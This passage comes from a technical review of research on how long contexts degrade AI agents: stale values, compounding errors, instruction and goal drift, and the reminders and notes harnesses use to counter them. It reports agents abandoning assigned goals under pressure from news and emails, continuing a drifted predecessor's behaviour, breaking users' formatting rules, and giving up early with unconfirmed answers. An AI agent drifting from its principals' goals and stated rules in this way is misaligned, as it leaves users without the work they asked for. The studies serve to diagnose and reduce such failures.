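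These models are more than a year old, but competing text still degrades the performance of newer ones. The 2026 flagships did worse when other unanswered problems surrounded the one they were asked to solve.

### Outdated values crowd out current ones

Earlier versions of the same information are an especially confusing kind of distractor in an agent's context. After an agent edits a file five times, the context may hold several copies of it, and only the last is correct. Psychologists call the corresponding problem in human memory *proactive interference*, in which older associations disrupt the recall of newer ones.

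Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a psychological test of this effect. They gave models a stream of 3 to 400 updates to each of 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Most mid-sized models reached zero accuracy by 400 updates, while the largest did better. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the final update. As updates increased, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually many were values that had never appeared.

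*Learning to Forget* (2026) explains that attention doesn't switch off outdated entries, so each one keeps competing for weight. For example, suppose the current value gets 20 times as much weight as any single outdated one. With 20 outdated values, the current value gets half of the total. With 399, it gets about 5%. This is only a sketch, since a real model has many attention heads, but it shows how outdated entries can together outweigh the current one even when each gets far less weight.

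More updates also make the context longer. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the stream of updates the same length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys but scored below 5% with all 46. A context of the same length can therefore do little harm or a lot, depending on the task. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of outdated values, though, because the stream contained the same number of them in both cases. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of random order, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed.

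Telling the model to forget earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 points with 100 updates per key, and errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented answer, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The inserted exchange weakens the influence of all the text before it, including any that an agent still needs.

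Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in only one of four pairs of models. All these experiments ended by May 2025, so current reasoning models may do better. A harness can avoid much of the problem by deleting the old copy of a file whenever the agent reads a new one.

### Errors that breed errors

Wrong steps tend to cluster (Section 1), but hard tasks alone could explain that. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether old errors also cause new ones by planting errors.

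In one experiment, the context contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, so the task requires no planning. Most of the models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest change to the total, so a model that correctly added to a wrong total still got the point. This gives a clean separation of two causes:

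- With a fully correct history, any fall in accuracy since the first turn comes from the longer context. Smaller models did get worse, but the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, remained almost perfect.
- With more errors in a history of the same length, any further fall comes from the errors. All the models got worse when they answered without reasoning first, and greater size didn't protect them.

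Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They think it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to approach each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

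Most leading agents now reason before they act, so this direct form of copying is probably less of a problem than it was. But an agent often has to rely on its earlier conclusions, such as which file contains a bug, and reasoning can't help if it starts from a false one. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20–48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. This is a rough estimate, because they looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes and couldn't change the histories to test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones.

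Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because the checks used up context and contained errors of their own. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits the task because only the latest total in the history matters.

### When a shorter history makes things worse

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that shortening the history made success decline faster as tasks grew longer. The study gave nine models sequences of up to 32 dependent operations, such as updates to account balances. The models received one operation per turn and saw either the full history or only recent turns and a state carried over from earlier ones. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. When all the operations came in a single message, success declined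 at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

The first half of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. Shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, which it might have used to stay on track, so the experiment shows that deletion can hurt performance but not that length is harmless. There were also so few operations that the contexts were probably too short for much rot. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old or small. Still, the contrast with Sinha and colleagues shows that deleting old turns can help or hurt, because those turns contain both mistakes and the material for correcting them, and the effect depends on which matters more.

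### A small addition that breaks a counter

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured several abilities in the same run. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including its errors, stayed in its context.

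Only one of the three abilities clearly declined during the runs. Over 20 runs, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps. Its copying and adding stayed about equally accurate throughout, although the data don't rule out a moderate decline. It got worse at recognizing duplicates, with the risk of a first error rising from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. It sometimes failed to recognize codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also mistook new codes for duplicates, once in the first half of all the runs combined and 39 times in the second. Interference from the many similar codes that had accumulated by then could be responsible, but length and elapsed time had also increased.

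Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, but its copying and adding showed no clear change. The added length probably doesn't explain this. The harness dropped each block after use, so the context at step 100 was only about 14% longer than before. A shorter block, which listed the codes seen so far, broke the count much sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. A list of irrelevant codes in the same format was about as harmful. Serval suggests that the blocks may disrupt the layout the model relies on to continue its count, but the experiments don't establish this.

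In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line with the correct count preceded every later record, it returned to the right number within two steps. The same line also protected the count against the irrelevant blocks over 200 steps:

| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong count, out of 20 | Share of answers with a wrong count |
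|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral line of the same length | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and correct count | 0 | 0% |

Only 4 of the 15 runs that received a single correction after the first error stayed correct to the end. The test software supplied the correct count, and an agent's harness can do the same only for things it can track itself, such as the number of files processed.

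Repeating the task's rules before every record hurt performance. In all eight runs on the main test machine, the model mishandled a duplicate within the first 25 steps. This small sample from a small model doesn't show that reminders are generally harmful, but a developer who adds one should check what else it changes. Larger Qwen3 models recognized duplicates better, but Serval tried the inserted blocks only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so their effect on current flagship models is unknown.

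### Web agents with long histories

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on live websites. The researchers split each of 56 tasks into two parts, the second of which depended on a detail from the first. An agent might first look for hotels near an airport, then receive a request for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They also moved the browser to the final page of the last inserted task.

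Without the insertions, the agents completed 40–50% of tasks. In long contexts, the success rate fell below 10% for the weakest. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had dropped from 44% to 3%, and that of o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the four, from 46% to 21%. The test changed length and content together, and the move to a different page made the second part harder at every length. The drop therefore shows how badly a cluttered history can affect an agent, but it does not isolate the effect of length.

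The data don't support the sharp contrast that Albayaydh and colleagues draw between failures of retrieval and these failures, which they describe as lost objectives and repetitive loops. Chung and colleagues recorded whether each agent returned to the right website, which it could do only by using the earlier part of its history. For three of the four models, the agent never returned to that site in more than half of the failed runs. In many of those runs, it carried on with the last inserted task, which was at the end of its context and matched the page it had open. One agent, for instance, looked for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a park map from Six Flags.

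Some agents retrieved only part of what they needed. One returned to the correct cruise company's site but ran a generic search without the route, then ended the task. Others got the right kind of result from the wrong site, such as basketball statistics from nba.com when the user had specified Yahoo. That breaks the user's instructions even if the statistics are correct. Such errors showed no clear trend with length, so they aren't evidence that longer contexts make agents break more rules.

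Chung and colleagues also had the agent summarize the relevant history before each action, which modestly improved success for three of the four models at 150,000 tokens. All four models are from 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date.

### Search agents that give up early

The best evidence on recent agents comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study gave hard research questions to agents built on four flagship open models, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As runs grew longer, the agents more often gave up or offered a wrong answer that they admitted they couldn't confirm, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these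 ways. The models also did this on questions they usually answered correctly in other attempts, so many of these runs probably stopped too soon.

Xia and colleagues used another model to label each step as progress or struggle (repeated failure or no progress). Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggle steps were generally more likely to end this way. Longer runs were also generally more likely to do so when the share of struggle steps was similar. Both length and a record of failure therefore seem to matter, although harder questions also lead to longer runs and more struggle.

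Two interventions give stronger evidence. In the first, the researchers told agents that had given up or offered an uncertain wrong answer to continue searching, up to twice per run. The share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended in one of these ways fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. In the second, the harness deleted all tool results older than the last three turns but kept the agent's own reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of documents, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% and Qwen3.5's from 72% to 78%. Both models also made about twice as many tool calls. Much of the gain thus came from extra searching, which the agents did without being told to once the old results were gone.

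The comparison is imperfect because the instruction to continue arrived after the agent had written that it couldn't find the answer, and that statement stayed in the context. The deletion also changed both the length and the content of the context, so it can't show which one had led the agents to give up. Xia and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers hide the reasoning that the analysis requires.

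## Why agents drift from instructions they can still read

An early study of instruction drift in chatbots suggested that a model's attention to an instruction fades as the conversation grows. Some developers still design agents around that explanation, but later experiments suggest it is incomplete because an agent's earlier actions can also cause drift.

### Drift within eight rounds of conversation

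In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question. A small program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

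Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. LLaMA2 also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen, so it must have picked up the behavior from the partner's messages. Both models are old, but newer ones imitate in similar ways.

### Attention dilution

New text takes attention weight away from old instructions (Section 1), an effect called *attention dilution*. If a model attended equally to every token, a 1,000-token system prompt would get 25% of the attention in a 4,000-token context, 5% at 20,000 tokens and 0.5% at 200,000.

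Each of a model's attention heads weights the text differently. Because these weights depend on relevance and position, some heads can still concentrate on a rule in a very long context. Li and colleagues tracked how much of one LLaMA2-7B head's attention went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between turns. Under equal attention, it would have shrunk with every new token. The researchers suggest that a model's own text stays close to what came before in its internal representation, while a partner's messages introduce something new. Tool results might have the same effect on an agent, but the study didn't include tools.

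The measurement shows only that attention and obedience fall together. Li and colleagues then changed the attention directly. Their method raises the system prompt's share of attention, *π*, to a power *k* between 0 and 1 and shrinks the other attention weights to compensate. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its system prompt more closely, but it scored lower on a test of general knowledge. More attention to an instruction therefore helps the model follow it, although this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the original drift.

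### Some rules fade while others hold

If dilution were the whole story, rules that stand side by side should weaken together. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that they don't. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. At the second turn, they read a file with eight formatting rules, three of which required something and five of which prohibited something. After 5 to 25 turns, the script asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against each rule. Mistral Large 3 obeyed six of the rules at these rates, with 30 trials per turn:

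| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. The table supports a narrower claim, since two of the prohibitions barely weakened. The rules against bullet points and code blocks work against a strong habit, since a model would probably use both in an incident report. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing phrase in more than half of its reports at every depth.

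Dilution could still explain the difference if a model needs more attention to suppress a habit than to add an incident number. The difference may also come from imitation, since every reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy, and so does every reply with bullet points. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with arithmetic errors. Gamage favors dilution but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

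The content of the added text also mattered. In another version of the test, the harness gave the models 20 extra tool definitions, totaling about 10,000 tokens. With these definitions, Mistral followed the rule against bullet points 50% of the time at turn 5, compared with 73% without them, and Qwen followed it 10% of the time, compared with 60%. In two other models, less relevant definitions of similar length did much less harm than the realistic ones, so length can't account for the whole effect.

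Results also varied widely by model. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials without the extra tools. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so it was failing to follow the rules from the start rather than drifting from them. All eight rules concerned formatting, so these rates may not apply to rules that have serious consequences when broken, such as "ask before deleting".

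### Whether drift levels off

It is natural to expect drift to accumulate for as long as a conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. They define drift at turn *t*, or *D*ₜ, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and those of GPT-4.1, which receives the user's goal and the same conversation. This quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It changes from turn to turn according to the equation

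*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ,

where *g* is a systematic push up or down, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* pushes drift up when it is low and down when it is high, drift settles around the level at which the average change is zero.

To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change at each turn:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

If *b* is negative, high drift tends to be followed by a fall, and the stable level is −*a*/*b*. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed format rules, while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the stable level was about 20.4. *b* was negative for every model.

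A negative slope doesn't by itself show that something pulls drift back toward a stable level. If drift varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the previous turn, *b* would be about −1. LLaMA-3.1-70B's slope was −1.05, which is consistent with drift that doesn't accumulate but doesn't show that anything corrects it. In a series this short, even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope. A slope below −2 would mean that drift overshoots its stable level by more each turn and never settles, and the slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders was −2.44. The measure also can't detect drift that the tested model shares with GPT-4.1.

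*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that drift did not level off in conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and the symptoms in their replies were still fading at the end. The paper suggests that in task-oriented conversations, the other party's requests may keep bringing up the goal, whereas the friend never restated the persona. If so, an agent may follow its goal more reliably than its side constraints. Each test result relates to the goal, but hours may pass before anything in the context relates to a rule about deleting files.

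Even if drift levels off, a small constant rate of violations still compounds over a long task.

### Agents under competing pressure

An agent's surroundings can also push it toward a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favored the other goal, but none contained a direct order to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

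When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. In the profit version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than their smaller counterparts. Some of this drift may be a reasonable response to unhappy stakeholders when the instructions don't rule out listening to them. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

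The agents found it harder to return to a goal after pursuing another. In a second test, the agent had to maximize profits temporarily, then recognize when that phase was over and go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of maximizing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Across models, agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

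Arike and colleagues then tested why a long temporary phase was harmful. In one version, they replaced it with a single token repeated to the same length, which kept the same distance between the system prompt and the agent's decisions. Drift was usually much lower. In another, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, so the agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their past behavior. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The first result is more direct evidence against dilution, although a repeated token is unusually easy to ignore.

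### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters when given the profit goal and a forceful prompt, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it continue for 10 quarters. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning turned on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a temporary 32-quarter goal. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought.

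A developer who starts a task with a cheap model and passes the transcript to a stronger one could run into the same problem. It is hard to predict how serious it would be. The pressure test relied on a single drifted transcript, with 10 runs per model. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. Prompt wording also affected the results. GPT-5-mini did worse when the prompt no longer specified that the investment budget included stocks the fund already held.

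In another experiment, the agent pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt, at the start of the context, to make emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3 consistently failed to switch goals. Claude with reasoning mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. So when a harness edits the system prompt during a task, the agent may continue the behavior recorded in its context instead of following the edit. Appending the change as a new message, as Codex does, avoids this.

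How often a model obeys its system prompt in a direct conflict with the user is a poor guide to how well it resists drift. Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that openly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they had switched reliably when the system prompt changed.

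### Real coding sessions

The investment agents faced deliberate pressure, whereas *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in 57 real sessions with the agents Claude Code and Codex, most of them software work. The researchers copied each session's context at several points and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. A model that would normally answer that it has no preferences might now choose Python. Another model rated from 0 to 3 how well each answer kept to the usual reserved manner of an AI assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

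In the main experiment, 23 models continued one session of 9,643 agent steps. For 17 of them, the real history lowered the rating by at least 0.30 compared with the filler. Because the two contexts were equally long, length alone can't explain the difference. Across all sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and didn't grow afterward. The history of an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agent work in general rather than a particular task. Compaction didn't undo the shift, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

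The size of the effect is uncertain. Over all sessions, it was 0.165 points in the main judge's ratings, but ratings from five judge models differed even on its direction. An extension in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points) and almost none in GPT-6. The ratings also measure tone, so they can shift without a model breaking a user's rule, such as when it names a favorite language.

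A separate test came closer to measuring rule-following. At the end of the context, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Anthropic models in this test broke these conditions more often after the real history than after filler. Putting an instruction last therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Newer models, however, often followed strict format instructions almost perfectly.

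A 78-token exchange that restated the assistant's role and showed one correctly formatted answer brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. On other format tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the role worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the exchange acts as a general reset, so its benefit may not depend on restating the role.

### How a harness decides when to give a reminder

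The obvious remedy for a badly placed instruction is to repeat it near the end of the context, where an extra copy of a math problem helped every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. An agent's harness has to decide when to do this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes one solution. Its developer noticed that in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, agents stopped doing things that the system prompt required, such as running tests after an edit. Repeating the whole prompt every few turns would have added many tokens of instructions that the agent didn't need at that moment. The harness therefore works as follows:

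1. After each round of tool calls, it checks for eight conditions. These include a failed command that the agent hasn't retried, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list.
2. If it finds one, it selects a short message written for that condition and fills in details, such as the unfinished items.
3. It checks how many times this message has already appeared. The limit is two for unfinished items, three for error recovery and one for several others.
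4. If the message is still within its limit, the harness adds it to the end of the context as a message from the user.

The limits are there because a reminder that appears at every step carries no information about the current step. It may also do harm, since each time the agent ignores it, the context gains another example of ignoring it. In early versions of this agent, some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. Serval's small experiment with constantly repeated rules provides some further evidence for limiting reminders.

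The developer reports that agents complied noticeably more often when reminders were labeled as user messages instead of system messages, and that specific advice such as "read the file again" worked better than "fix the issue". These observations come from building one product, and the report includes no measurements of them. Gamage's advice to repeat prohibitions at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen is also untested. Those intervals are based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below half, and no version of that experiment included reminders.

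Event-based reminders also depend on the harness detecting when to send them. The harness can easily detect a command that deletes files, but it can then also block the command until the user approves. Reminders are more useful for rules that software can't check, such as keeping a change within the scope of the request.

### What controlled tests of reminders found

Li and colleagues tested repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages. This reduced drift, and it worked better than their attention-boosting method late in a conversation, though not early on. However, the repeated prompts used up a large part of the context, and scores on the general-knowledge test fell as repetition increased.

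Leins and colleagues compared reminders that differed in timing and content across 1,200 conversations with the simulated student. After every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest exchange, for a total between 0 and 54. In some conversations, the harness added a reminder three times on a fixed schedule. In others, it added one whenever the total had moved too far from its first value. The reminder was either the full persona description, a two-sentence instruction to follow the persona, or a new instruction from a monitoring model about the behaviors that had changed.

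| Message | Timing | Average symptom score, first and last | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5, 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9, 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift was detected | 26.6, 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3, 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift was detected | 26.2, 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When drift was detected | 26.6, 18.9 | 87% |

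Every kind of message slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Adapting the timing brought no clear overall benefit, even though the harness typically sent four or five of the short or full messages instead of three. The behavior had already changed by the time the harness detected drift. A less sensitive trigger might at least have reduced the number of messages, but the study didn't test one.

Content made a much bigger difference. But the specific instructions had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote them saw the same 18 ratings that determined the result. The instructions may have improved those ratings more than overall performance. The study also didn't test these instructions on a fixed schedule.

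The effect of the short and full messages wore off quickly. The harness removed each one after the student's next reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over intervals without a message and barely changed over intervals with one. The intervals without a message include the initial decline, before any message was sent, which exaggerates the contrast. Sending five messages instead of three helped only slightly. Playing a character is quite different from obeying a user's rule while running tools, so the percentages may not carry over to agents.

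In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reminders on a coding agent running on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The agent attempted problems from three collections of real software issues. When a tool result called for it, the harness added a reminder that applied only to the next decision, such as to respond to an error or check an edit. With reminders, the average share of problems solved rose from 36.6% to 39.2%. In a separate comparison on 200 tasks, reminders also reduced the number of errors in all four categories the researchers tracked. One category covered changes that went beyond what the task justified. Such changes are close to breaking a side constraint, but the study didn't test side constraints that users stated explicitly.

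The gain was modest partly because the model often ignored the reminders, correcting or avoiding the error after only 45.8% of them. Training on examples of following reminders, together with general coding practice, raised this to 77.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained the model further to act as if it had received reminders when it hadn't, and to repeat what had worked in its own successful runs. This raised the share of problems it solved without reminders from 41.6% to 47.9%.

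## Scratchpads and running notes inside the context

An agent can also keep a *scratchpad*, which is text in the context where it records intermediate results or plans for its own later use. Notes use tokens, so it isn't obvious that they help. They might help by putting information in a better position in the context, giving the model more computation before it acts, or letting the harness remove older text. Most experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

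### A running total over 50 tool results

Suppose an agent has to report the sum of 50 invoices and opens one per tool call. Each result is about 2,000 tokens long and contains one amount. With a scratchpad, the agent writes a line after each result, such as "Invoice 20: 240. Total: 5,550."

| | Without a scratchpad | With a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must find at the end | 50 amounts scattered over 100,000 tokens | The last total and the newest amount |
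| Distance to the farthest item | About 100,000 tokens | About 2,000 tokens |
| Additions left to do | 49 | 1 |

Errors still compound with a scratchpad. If the agent handles each amount correctly 99% of the time, it has a 60% chance of getting the sum right with either method. The scratchpad helps because it makes each step easier. A model that finds 99% of scattered amounts might update a recent line correctly 99.9% of the time, which would raise its chance of getting the sum right to 95%.

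However, one wrong entry corrupts every later total. Suppose the total after invoice 19 is 5,310, but the agent copies it as 5,130. Every later total is then 180 too low, but none looks wrong because each follows correctly from the one before. Serval's planted counting error persisted in the same way. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a general weakness of scratchpads, which preserve intermediate results but don't check the step from one result to the next.

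Writing each amount beside the total gives some protection because the agent can re-add the 50 short lines later. The agent can also check every entry as it is made. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short code through a long series of calculations that depend on earlier results. The model could keep track of the exact values when its reasoning stayed in the context and a vote among repeated calculations decided the arithmetic. If one calculation is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is right 99.97% of the time. The extra computation, rather than any change in layout, then raises the chance of 50 correct updates from 60% to over 98%.

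An agent that can run code should use a script for a plain sum. Notes matter more for things a script can't calculate, such as which explanations of a bug the agent has already ruled out.

### The original scratchpad experiments

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the technique in *Show Your Work* (2021). A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is, so if it has to answer immediately, it must fit the whole calculation into that amount. The researchers trained models to write the intermediate steps first. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model wrote the sum of the last digits and the carry, then the next digits, then the answer.

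Models trained on sums of up to 8 digits failed completely on 9- and 10-digit sums without a scratchpad, but with one, their accuracy improved steadily with model size. On polynomial problems, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a model given only four worked examples, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model trained on the task.

Position in the context can't explain much of this gain, because the problems and scratchpads were short. Nye and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned more from the worked steps during training. They retrained scratchpad-trained models to answer directly, and these models did not do significantly better than models trained only to answer directly. The gain therefore seems to depend on writing the steps while answering. Writing them both adds computation and stores the results, and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

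A model also needs training to use a scratchpad well. When the researchers trained a model on only 374 programming problems, it correctly predicted program output on 5.1% of tasks with a scratchpad and 10.3% without one. With far more training data, the scratchpad version reached 26.6%. Current reasoning models have had extensive training of this kind, and their reasoning serves as a scratchpad by default.

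### Plans and to-do lists

Agents also use notes to track what they still have to do. Manus, a general-purpose agent, used to keep a to-do list in a file and rewrite it as it completed items. Ji (2025), a co-founder of Manus, explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the rewriting was meant to *recite* the plan, putting a fresh copy at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to overlook it. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, enough to leave the original request far back in the context. Ji gives no measurement of the benefit.

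In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering*, from October 2025, Ji estimated that updating the list had accounted for perhaps a third of the agent's actions in some early tasks. By then, Manus had replaced the list with a separate agent that manages the plan. Schmid (2025) reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the harness now inserts the plan only when the main agent needs it.

A harness can also show the agent its plan at every step without making the agent rewrite it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that adds the current plan to each model call but doesn't store it in the history, so outdated copies never accumulate. The agent changes the plan only when it needs to. The study compared four models with and without this feature on two sets of coding tasks. With it, weaker models solved more tasks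 but cost more to run, because they kept working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models solved about as many tasks as before but cost less, because they repeated fewer checks after an edit.

The weaker models' gain thus came partly from extra work. The version without the plan also lacked the instructions to make one, so the comparison can't show whether making the plan or seeing it again improved the results.

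Some evidence suggests that storing a plan helps an agent follow it. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), removing only the record of an agent's commitments made the agent abandon its plan at almost every step. But the agent completed no tasks in any version, so the experiment can't show that following the plan was useful.

### Showing the state and acting on it

An accurate list doesn't guarantee correct action. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents simulated projects in which some steps depended on others. The user requested steps out of order, canceled some, and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step once and refuse the rest, so many of the possible errors were violations of the user's rules. These are the results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, on projects with 15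 steps:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| An instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a block on forbidden actions | 98% |

In one run, the user mentioned a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway.

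The checklist's 17-point gain can't come from a shorter context, since the harness added the checklist to the full conversation. The harnessworked out the state and put the result at the end, so the agent did no extra reasoning. The instructions also included what the state implied for the current request, which took an extra model call to work out.

A status list that the agent wrote itself, with no check on its accuracy, worked better than the accurate checklist, possibly because the agent had to think about each step's status to write it down. This advantage disappeared on another benchmark, PM-Bench, where the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when a task was due. There, a smaller model did worse when the harness blocked actions it flagged as wrong than it did with the conversation alone, because the harness's checks were unreliable. Reasoning at every turn narrowed the gaps in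 the table, but Qwen3-235B still made too many errors with the checklist.

### Thinking between tool calls

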